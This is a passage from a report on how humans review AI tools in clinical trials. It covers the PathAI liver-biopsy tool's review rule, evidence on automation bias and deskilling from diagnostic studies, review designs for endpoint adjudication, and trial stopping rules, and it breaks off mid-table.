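1. The pathologist checks the quality of the sample, the stain and the scan.
2. She compares her own view of each feature with the tool's score. If they differ by no more than one point, she accepts the tool's score and signs out the case.
3. If they differ by two points or more, she rejects the score and the slide goes to a second pathologist.
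4. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one enters her own score, which is final.

PathAI added the last step in writing after the EMA asked what would happen if the two pathologists failed to reach a consensus. The company expects such cases to be rare.

Because the scales are so short, the rule excludes most of the objections the pathologist could make. The table, derived from the rule, lists the scores she would have to favour to reject the tool's score.

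| Tool's score | Ballooning (0–2) | Steatosis or inflammation (0–3) | Fibrosis (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 1 | None | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
| 3 | – | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | – | – | 0, 1 or 2 |

If the tool gives ballooning a 1, the pathologist can reject the score only because of another disease or a problem with the sample. In one test set, the tool gave ballooning a 1 in about 40% of biopsies.

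The EMA says the rule is meant to reduce individual bias and inconsistency. This is a reasonable aim, since two experts reading the same slide often differ by a point. If pathologists could adjust every score to match their own habits, they would reintroduce the variation the tool was meant to remove. PathAI also points to enrolment bias, where pathologists tend to score borderline biopsies in the direction that lets the patient into the trial. The rule prevents this by not letting pathologists change a score by one point.

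But a single point can decide whether a patient enters a trial or counts as having improved. Suppose the tool gives a patient 1 each for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning. The activity score is 3, so the trial excludes the patient. The pathologist would have given 2 for each feature, a total of 6, well above the threshold. The pathologist still has to accept all three of the tool's scores, because the rule applies to each feature separately and no score differs by more than one point.

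The fibrosis endpoint is even more sensitive, because a patient can meet it by improving one stage. Suppose the tool and the pathologist both score a patient at stage 3 before treatment, but a year later the tool's score is stage 2 and the pathologist's is still stage 3. The trial records an improvement that the only human reader did not see. In the main validation study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. If disagreements on a patient's first and second biopsies are independent, 28% to 39% of patients would have a one-point disagreement on a given feature in at least one biopsy. Many of these disagreements would not change the patient's recorded outcome, but some would.

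The rule also prevents a pathologist from changing a score that differs from hers by one point, but if the difference is two points, her score can prevail over both the tool and a second pathologist. This might tempt a pathologist who is sure the tool is one point off to report a difference of two.

### What the validation found

The main validation study tested the full procedure, including the pathologist's review, on 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials of obeticholic acid, pegbelfermin and semaglutide. The reference standard was the panel method, with two expert liver pathologists and a third to break ties. Six other pathologists scored the biopsies with the tool, one for each biopsy. Another eight scored them without it, at least three for each biopsy. PathAI then measured agreement with the panel by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

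| Feature | AI alone | AI-assisted | Single manual reader | Three manual readers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.743 |
| Inflammation | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.443 |
| Ballooning | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.522 |
| Fibrosis | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.719 |

The first three columns of results come from the EMA opinion. The last comes from PathAI and uses a later analysis that combined the panel's votes slightly differently, but this changed the AI-assisted results by no more than 0.003.

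The tool clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists agree least. For steatosis and fibrosis, a pathologist using it did no better than one working alone. The study's criterion for success was non-inferiority, meaning AI-assisted agreement could be no more than 0.1 below that of manual readers, and the tool met it for all four features.

PathAI compared the assisted pathologist with three manual readers, a harder test than a comparison with one, because the EMA pointed out that a pathologist using the tool would replace a panel, not an individual. The assisted pathologist did better than the three readers on ballooning but worse on the other features, by 0.067 for steatosis and 0.064 for fibrosis. PathAI reports that the results were still within the 0.1 margin. A sponsor that switches from a panel to the tool would therefore probably lose some accuracy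 on fibrosis but gain more consistent scoring and reduce pathologists' workload.

The tool gave the same scores every time it analysed the same image, but scanning the slides again changed some of them. When a laboratory rescanned the slides on another day, 93% to 96% of scores stayed the same. Across three laboratories with different scanners and operators, 85% to 91% did, so a new scan at another site could change as many as 15% of scores for some features. The pathologist can ask for a new scan or stain if the image is poor, but if the image looks fine and the score has shifted by one point, the rule does not let her correct it.

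Some of the tool's weaknesses are close to the enrolment threshold. Compared with manual readers, it correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel placed at fibrosis stage 2 or 3, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. If a trial screened 1,000 people, half of them at stage 2 or 3, the tool would find about 46 more who met the fibrosis criterion and admit about 43 more who did not. The EMA notes that the tool was worse at identifying stage 1 and at ruling out stage 3, and considers it debatable whether this was due to chance. If the tool scores a biopsy as stage 2 and the pathologist sees stage 1, the one-point difference does not allow her to keep the patient out.

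### Why review barely changed the scores

Human review raised weighted kappa by 0.001 to 0.003 for three features and by 0.017 for fibrosis. The rule turned every disagreement smaller than two points into an acceptance, and the pathologists differed from the tool by two points in only 0.27% of cases for steatosis (about 4 scores) and 1.83% for fibrosis (about 26 scores), the lowest and highest rates among the four features. The AI-assisted scores could therefore hardly have differed from the tool's own, so the small gains don't show that the pathologists had little to add.

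The limit is clearest for fibrosis. The EMA reports that the tool and the panel agreed on about 64% of fibrosis stages, so they differed on about 36%. Even if every two-point rejection had replaced a wrong stage with the right one, review would have corrected only about one in 20 of these differences. In the first section's formula for net gain, the rule keeps low both the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and the share of right scores that she makes wrong, so an excellent pathologist and a careless one would produce nearly the same results.

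Even the small gain for fibrosis may not come entirely from pathologists correcting the tool's scores. The AI-assisted analysis includes 23 fewer biopsies than the analysis of the tool alone, which suggests that pathologists declined to score some slides that the tool had scored. Excluding poor slides can raise agreement even if pathologists correct no scores.

The EMA noticed that the tool performed about equally well with and without a pathologist. The agency accepted that a pathologist's involvement had "face value" but asked the company, PathAI, to justify its usefulness with data. PathAI gave reasons but no data. It considered a pathologist an important control because new trials might involve a drug that works in a new way, different entry criteria or a different staining protocol. The pathologist also has to confirm the diagnosis, check that the sample is adequate and notice other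 diseases, which the tool has not been trained to do. In the same reply, PathAI defended the limits on changing scores as necessary for consistency.

These are good reasons to keep a pathologist, but weighted kappa measures hardly any of them. In an earlier test of 250 cases, expert readers judged 19 of the activity-score slides and 29 of the fibrosis slides impossible to evaluate. PathAI says that the tool did not fail on these slides and that it always returns a score if tissue is present. Without a pathologist, a trial could therefore use confident-looking scores from slides that nobody should have scored. Checking the scores is a separate job, however, and the validation offers little evidence that the pathologist does it usefully.

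### Three readings of a low rejection rate

A two-point disagreement rate below 2% might mean that the tool is good. For ballooning and inflammation, the tool agreed with the panel better than individual pathologists did, so many one-point objections would probably have made the scores worse. This explanation is weaker for fibrosis, where the tool matched the panel's exact stage more often than manual readers did (64% against 54%) but had about the same weighted kappa.

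The rate might also reflect the rule itself. Pathologists differed from the tool by two points or more in at most 1.83% of cases on any feature, but they differed by any amount in roughly 15% to 24%. The higher range better describes how often an expert would have scored the biopsy differently. If a trial keeps only the accepted scores, its records will show the lower figure.

Finally, the pathologists saw the tool's scores during their review, so automation bias may have led them to defer to it. They did not defer completely, or they would not have recorded one-point differences in so many cases. In the study of manual readers described above, pairs of pathologists gave different scores in 30% to 55% of cases, so pathologists seem to disagree with the tool less often than with each other. Deference would explain this, but so would the tool's training, because a score close to the average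 of ten pathologists should be nearer to each pathologist's score than two pathologists' scores are to each other. The two studies also used different biopsies.

Some pathologists read the same slides with and without the tool, between 86 and 216 slides per feature. Their agreement with the panel barely changed for steatosis and fibrosis but improved clearly for inflammation. These slides could help settle the question if someone counted how often each pathologist replaced a correct score with a wrong one from the tool, and how often they did the reverse. The EMA opinion reports only overall agreement.

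Near-perfect agreement between assisted pathologists is just as ambiguous. When several of them used the tool on the same 79 slides (74 of which had fibrosis scores), weighted kappa between pairs was 1 for inflammation and at least 0.906 for the other features. Between pairs of manual readers, kappa for inflammation ranged from −0.047 (no better than chance) to 0.466. But suppose the tool scores inflammation as 2, while one pathologist would give it a 1 and another a 3. Both scores are within a point of the tool's, so both pathologists accept the 2, and the study records perfect agreement even though their own scores differ by two points.

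This consistency can still help a trial, because random scoring errors make a drug's effect harder to detect. But agreement between assisted readers does not independently confirm that a score is right, because they are all largely repeating the same tool's output.

### A locked version

The EMA qualified one "locked" version of the tool, which means that the developer cannot modify or replace the machine learning model, according to the EMA's summary. If the model changed between a patient's first and last biopsies, an apparent improvement might come from the new version and not from the drug. The qualification also covers only one type of scanner, the Aperio AT2.

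PathAI can still change the locked tool, but major changes may require a new qualification. The company defines a major change as one that affects safety or effectiveness, such as new equipment, new features or a launch in a new country. Smaller changes can go ahead with less testing. PathAI had already made three changes that it classed as low-risk, and it told the EMA that version 1.5 would remove some exploratory features without altering the algorithm. The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company that uses the tool has to document every change, including minor ones, when it applies for approval of its drug.

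The EMA also asked whether many small changes could add up to a large one. PathAI acknowledged the risk and said the pathologist's involvement would help in evaluating such changes. The two-point rule weakens this answer. If an update made the tool score fibrosis one stage too low in some patients, pathologists might notice, but they would still have to accept the scores, so the rejection rate would not rise. PathAI's internal procedure protects better against this risk because it assesses each change together with all those since the last regulatory submission.

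Even a model that never changes can become less accurate if laboratories adopt new stains, scanner settings drift or trials recruit patients with milder disease. The EMA calls this temporal degradation and found that PathAI's plans did not appear to address it. Milder disease is a particular concern because only 0.9% of biopsies in the main validation set had fibrosis stage 0 and only 0.8% had no inflammation. The agency recommends that the company set a minimum performance level and retrain the model if it falls below it. Retraining would restore accuracy but change the model, so the new version might need a new qualification.

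### Monitoring and the analysis of rejected slides

PathAI plans to collect cases from trials that use the tool, compare its scores with those of an expert panel, and track how often they differ by one point and by two. It will collect extra cases at the lowest levels of fibrosis and inflammation and investigate significant shifts. The comparison with a panel is essential because pathologists have so far rejected a negligible number of scores, according to the EMA, and a steady drift of one point would not lead them to reject more.

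The EMA had a separate concern about the few slides that pathologists do reject. Most of a trial's scores would come from the tool, but the scores for these slides would come from two human readers. As with escalation, this could bias the result if the drug made rejections more common in the treatment group. The agency therefore advises drug companies to plan a sensitivity analysis, in which they calculate the drug's effect once with the human scores for the rejected slides and once with the tool's scores for those slides.

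The recommended analysis is sensible but covers very little of the data. In a trial with 900 follow-up biopsies, a rejection rate of 1.83% would affect about 16 fibrosis scores. Changing those scores would rarely alter the result unless nearly all of them came from one group. The analysis leaves out one-point disagreements, which would affect 135 to 198 biopsies for each feature at the rates seen in the validation.

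Rescoring a whole trial can change its conclusion. PathAI applied the tool, without a pathologist's review, to biopsies from FALCON 1, a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin. The difference in response between the drug and placebo was not statistically significant under the original manual scoring (p = 0.148) but was under the tool's (p = 0.013), according to figures presented by Katy Wack of PathAI and the EMA's account of the trial. This does not show that the tool was right, because nobody knows, independently of these scores, which patients had improved.

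In other trials the choice of reader mattered less. In the phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the tool found that the disease had resolved without fibrosis worsening in 26% of patients on the drug and 7% on placebo, while the central pathologist found 25% and 6%. In the phase 3 trial, the tool recorded somewhat lower response rates in all groups but supported the same conclusions. The EMA was somewhat reassured because rescoring strengthened some apparent drug effects and weakened others, which suggests that the tool does not systematically favour the drug.

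A drug company could learn more by having the pathologist record her own score for every feature, even where the rule requires her to accept the tool's. It could then calculate the drug's effect from each set of scores. If the two results agreed, the one-point rule would have made little difference to that trial. If they differed, a panel could read the biopsies where a single point decided whether the patient entered the trial or counted as a responder. The pathologist's scores would be most informative if she entered them before seeing the tool's, though she would then lose some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

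## Why reviewers miss AI errors, and which review designs help

Pathologists who see an AI tool's score for a biopsy before giving their own may drift towards it, a tendency called automation bias. They cannot copy the tool's score if they score the biopsy first. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but the experiments below come mostly from medical diagnosis. One of the few examples from trials is the comparison of cancer chart reviews, in which coordinators did worse with AI on the items that the system often got wrong.

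Results from studies of diagnosis may not apply to trials. Endpoint adjudicators can check the AI against a written definition, which should make its errors easier to catch. They are usually blinded to treatment, and because they never meet the patient, they cannot settle a doubt by asking a question or ordering a test. They may read hundreds of similar files and rarely learn whether they were right, which should make AI errors harder to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The experiments below are therefore better evidence that automation bias exists than of how large it would be in a trial.

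### Experiments with wrong AI answers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false alarms from AI affect readers of brain scans. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. The table gives the results of both experiments by the readers' experience.

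| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans called normal, no AI | Same scans called normal, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It seems to have fully protected readers of the brain scans, but each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Those figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap comes from the help radiologists got from right suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes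 from AI.

A newer experiment used the real errors of a commercial product. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 10 (71%) alone and five or six (39%) with AI.

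False alarms did less harm. On those 14 cases, the median reader's specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. But readers always did the AI round second, so the study cannot distinguish automation bias from a growing reluctance to report cancer, which could also produce both changes. If the pattern is real, an adjudicator is more likely to overlook a heart attack that the AI missed than to accept one it wrongly reported.

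Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

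The harm was probably greater on the three altered cases. It was about 28 points if the scores average all six cases and the physicians did equally well on the other three. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. Because every physician had access to AI advice, the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

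### Errors the AI causes and errors it confirms

A reviewer who accepts an AI's wrong answer may have been misled by it, or might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) separates the two possibilities with a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model called PulmoFoundation. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them (77.5%). But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and only 12 had changed from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

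Automation bias may have stopped some of the other 81 from reconsidering, but the main finding is that people and AI often fail on the same cases. Pathologists working without AI were wrong on at least 68% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 17% of all cases. A sponsor therefore cannot assume that a reviewer who is right 95% of the time overall will catch close to 95% of an AI system's errors.

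Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone and two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), the expert had been right alone but followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29, the AI's estimate led the expert to correct a mistake.

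The 7% understates the risk, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. With AI, the estimates were closer to the true percentage on average, but slightly more of them moved to the wrong side of the threshold than to the correct side. More accurate estimates therefore might not improve eligibility decisions in a trial that uses a fixed threshold.

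The experts had only 10 seconds for half of the images. They followed the AI into error just as often under time pressure, 19 times in 280, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an adjudicator's confidence after seeing an AI verdict is a poor sign that she has checked it.

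### When a human and an AI do better together

Reviewers can also reduce accuracy by rejecting the AI's correct answers. The counts from the PulmoFoundation trial imply that pathologists were right in about 83% of readings alone and 91% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 98%. Pathologists using the AI corrected 26 of its 120 errors but gave a wrong diagnosis in about 366 readings where the AI was right. By the net-gain formula in the first section, human review lowered accuracy by about 6 points compared with the AI alone, almost entirely because pathologists rejected correct diagnoses.

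*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

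When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

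In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about the escalation systems that sponsors are considering for endpoints.

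The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers had a condition in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Results in that condition were somewhat better than in the other studies, although the evidence was tentative. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have had another cause.

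Like most of these participants, endpoint adjudicators usually get no feedback on whether they were right, because the committee's decision is final. Feedback may not be enough anyway, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

### Loss of skill

Long use of AI could also make reviewers worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

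According to Scimex, the researchers stress that the study was observational. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, for example if doctors kept the AI for higher-risk patients. The study covered one AI system and only experienced doctors, so it did not measure the effect on trainees. If the examinations were split evenly between the two periods, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would be about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Allowing for the small number of doctors (19) would widen it.

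Other studies have not found the same loss of skill, so it is a reasonable worry but not an established effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective trial that measured how often doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm, a quality measure from Norway's endoscopy registry. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that a prospective trial, probably this one, found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring.

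Loss of skill would matter more in adjudication than these studies suggest, because developers train and test AI adjudicators on committee decisions. If adjudicators lost skill, the reference standard and the review would both get worse, and agreement between them could stay high. A sponsor could set aside one file in ten for adjudicators to read without AI. This gives up the time the AI would have saved on those files, but it keeps adjudicators in practice and shows how they perform alone.

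### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the order of review in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other wrote down their own answers first, then saw the analysis and revised or kept their answers. The second group's average score was 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The first group averaged 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. Judging first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), or about a minute and a half longer after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

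Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's output, so their trial cannot show whether judging a case before seeing that output protects physicians against AI errors. When the physicians pasted their own answers into the AI system, its analysis appeared to follow those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. An AI verdict is a useful check on an adjudicator only if the system produces it without access to the adjudicator's verdict.

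A reviewer who judges first can still defer to the AI after seeing its answer. In an experiment in Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Human-AI Coevolution's *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* gives a rate of 36.1% for automation bias, measured when the advice came before the radiologist's decision. It gives 33.9% for anchoring bias, which seems to be the rate of wrong revisions when the advice came after. If so, judging first made almost no difference. The experts in Rosbach's experiment had also judged first, two weeks earlier, and some still replaced right answers with wrong ones. The benefit of judging first therefore probably comes from recording the first answer and acting on it, though the trial then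 loses any useful revisions too.

### Source passages, explanations and confidence

As in prescreening, source passages help a reviewer check what the AI found but not notice what it missed. In an eye-tracking study of mammograms by Taib and colleagues, readers fixated on the image slightly less often when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). A highlighted passage could similarly make the rest of the file look less important to an adjudicator. Highlights also take time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time in the same study rose from 25 seconds with no AI marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A reasonable compromise is to require the adjudicator to open at least one document that the AI did not cite, though this is untested.

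Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. In Berger and colleagues' re-analysis, people working with AI who received explanations without feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31), while those who received both did somewhat better (*g* = 0.30, though the interval included zero). One plausible reason is that people who never learn when the AI is wrong take an explanation as evidence that it is right.

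The clearest claim that explanations make reviewers more likely to accept wrong outputs comes from the Milan experiment, but accounts of it conflict. Some of the radiologists' readings came with heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the image influenced the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's headline says that AI can make an error more persuasive, but Human-AI Coevolution reports that heatmaps roughly halved both biases, to about 17%. Until the results are clearer, a sponsor should test explanations on wrong outputs before adding them to an adjudicator's screen.

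Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. A more specific warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

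The case ratings came from three language models from different families, so they worked more like a second opinion than the AI's own confidence. The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it cannot show which one helped. Its main weakness for endpoint work is that other models may find planted errors easy to spot. Real errors often arise because a file is misleading, and such a file could mislead all the models. A green light would then give the adjudicator one more reason to accept a wrong verdict. Hiding the ratings until she has entered her own verdict would avoid this, but then they could not direct her attention to doubtful files while she reads.

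### Giving reasons for acceptance as well as rejection

In many review systems, reviewers must give a reason only when they reject the AI's answer. This makes accepting it easier, particularly late in a long session. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove the difference in effort, but no one seems to have tested this directly.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Asking reviewers for their reasons could help a trial sponsor tell these changes apart. The sponsor would want to encourage changes made after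 another look at the image, but would learn little from changes based on trust in the AI.

Free-text reasons would take time to write and would probably soon turn into stock phrases. It may be better to ask the adjudicator which part of the endpoint definition decided the case and which document supports it. If that took 30 seconds per file, it would add a little over eight hours of work per 1,000 files. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. That record would show who changed their mind, and the adjudicator's answers would help explain why.

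### A suspected heart attack with two independent verdicts

In this invented example, a trial combines several of these measures. A 71-year-old participant with kidney disease goes to hospital with chest pain. His troponin is above the normal limit in two tests three hours apart, but the values are almost the same. The trial's definition of a heart attack requires troponin to rise or fall. The AI system classifies the event as a heart attack because both values are high.

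The review then goes as follows:

1. The adjudicator reads the file without the AI's verdict. She enters "no heart attack", cites the stable troponin values and locks her answer.
2. The software compares the two verdicts. If they had matched, the case would have closed.
3. Because they differ, a third reader receives the file without either verdict and makes the final decision.

The adjudicator never has to defend her answer against the AI's, and the third reader cannot favour whichever verdict came from a colleague. Trial staff could show both of them the AI's verdict after the case closes, so they learn where the AI tends to go wrong.

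The table shows estimated errors in 1,000 such files. The AI gets 100 wrong, and the adjudicator, working alone, gets 50 wrong. The third reader is wrong in 10% of disputed files, which are harder than average.

| Arrangement | Errors both share | Files sent to third reader | Final errors | Files read in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator judges first, errors unrelated to the AI's | 5 | 140 | 19 | 1,140 |
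| Adjudicator judges first, errors overlap with the AI's | 25 | 100 | 35 | 1,100 |
| Adjudicator sees the AI's verdict first | 50 | 60 | 56 | 1,060 |

In the second row, the adjudicator makes half of her 50 mistakes on files that the AI also gets wrong. This is more realistic than the first row, because the pathologists in the PulmoFoundation trial often failed on the same cases as the model. In the last row, she accepts half of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 10 of its 900 correct verdicts. The final number of errors is slightly higher than the 50 she would have made alone, because nobody re-examines a wrong verdict when she and the AI agree on it.

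Using a second human adjudicator instead of the AI would leave about 12 errors per 1,000 files if the two people's mistakes were unrelated, but would require 2,095 readings. Replacing one of two adjudicators with an AI system would therefore save almost half the reading but leave 7 to 23 more errors per 1,000 files. That difference would be smaller if the two human adjudicators made some of the same mistakes. Compared with a single adjudicator working alone, an adjudicator paired with an AI system requires 10% to 14% more reading but leaves fewer errors.

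The second reader also has to be independent of the AI. If two very experienced radiologists from Dratsch's experiment had each seen the same wrong suggestion, both would have been wrong on the same case about 30% of the time, even if neither influenced the other. Similarly, pathologists who used the biopsy tool agreed almost perfectly because its one-point rule turned different opinions into the same score.

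### Planted cases and limits on workload

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that false-negative errors in mammography rise as disease becomes less common. The same should apply to AI errors, so reviewers may become less likely to notice an AI system's mistakes as the system improves.

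A sponsor can counter this by planting files with a known answer and a wrong AI verdict among the real ones. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 files. Adding 21 planted files would double the share of wrong verdicts from 2% to 4% and give reviewers about 2% more to read. It is unclear whether doubling the share is enough to change reviewers' behaviour. Wolfe raised a similar doubt about using AI to remove half of the normal mammograms, which would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

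Planted files would also give adjudicators feedback, which their work otherwise lacks. If the software shows the right answer after each planted file, an adjudicator can learn, for example, that the AI system confuses stable troponin with a rising value. Berger's results make this promising, but they do not come from planted files, and there seems to be no direct evidence that planting files keeps trial adjudicators alert.

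To use this method, experts have to prepare convincing test files and agree on the answers, and the sponsor has to keep the files out of the trial's results. Adjudicators should know in advance that some cases are tests, or they may feel deceived when they find out. They may also learn to recognise planted files if these are tidier than real ones, so the best test files are probably genuine ones from completed trials, chosen because the AI system got them wrong. If the planted errors are all easy to spot, adjudicators will learn to look for that kind.

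Limits on workload have even less direct support. Rosbach's countdown made errors larger, but a 10-second limit is very different from having 40 files to finish in an evening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time radiologists took to read an examination from 21 seconds to 13, while sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. The test set contained far more cancers than normal screening, so the size of these changes may differ in practice. The result is still a reason for caution if sponsors respond to faster reviews by giving each adjudicator more files, because adjudicators may then have no time to read past the AI's summary. A cap on files per session would prevent that, but the sponsor would have to recruit more adjudicators or wait longer for results.

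## Stopping, dosing and adapting a trial: committees that can overrule a model

A committee that accepts a wrong recommendation to stop a trial or raise the dose affects everyone still taking part, whereas an adjudicator who accepts a wrong AI verdict miscounts one event. Trials used formal rules for stopping and dosing long before language models existed, and the people in charge can usually overrule those rules. Their experience is the closest precedent for a committee deciding whether to follow an AI system.

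### Why a stopping boundary is only advice

Researchers who test accumulating results several times have more chances to be misled by luck. If a drug does nothing and they test it five times at the usual 5% level, about 14% of trials will show a "significant" effect at least once. A stopping boundary reduces this risk by requiring much stronger evidence at interim looks. The common Haybittle–Peto rule allows a trial to stop early for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001, which means that an ineffective drug would produce a difference that large at any one look in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

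When the trial crosses the boundary, the data monitoring committee weighs that result with the rest of the evidence before advising the sponsor, so the crossing alone does not stop the trial.

A committee that stops a trial for benefit before the results reach the boundary increases the chance of a false claim of benefit. Continuing after the results cross the boundary does not, because the drug still has to pass the final test. A sponsor could reasonably give a committee more freedom to continue than to declare early success.

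### CHARM: continuing past the boundary

The CHARM programme compared candesartan, a blood pressure drug, with placebo in 7,599 patients with chronic heart failure. One committee of two physicians and a statistician monitored its three trials, each in a different group of patients. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure Assessment* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes what the committee saw and why it let the trials continue.

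The boundary applied to deaths from any cause across all three trials. Stopping for benefit required a p-value below 0.0001 in the first 18 months and below 0.001 after that. Stopping for harm required less evidence, with limits of 0.001 and then 0.01. The table leaves out the first analysis, when only 12 patients had died.

| Analysis | Deaths on candesartan | Deaths on placebo | p-value | Needed to stop for benefit |
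|---|---|---|---|---|
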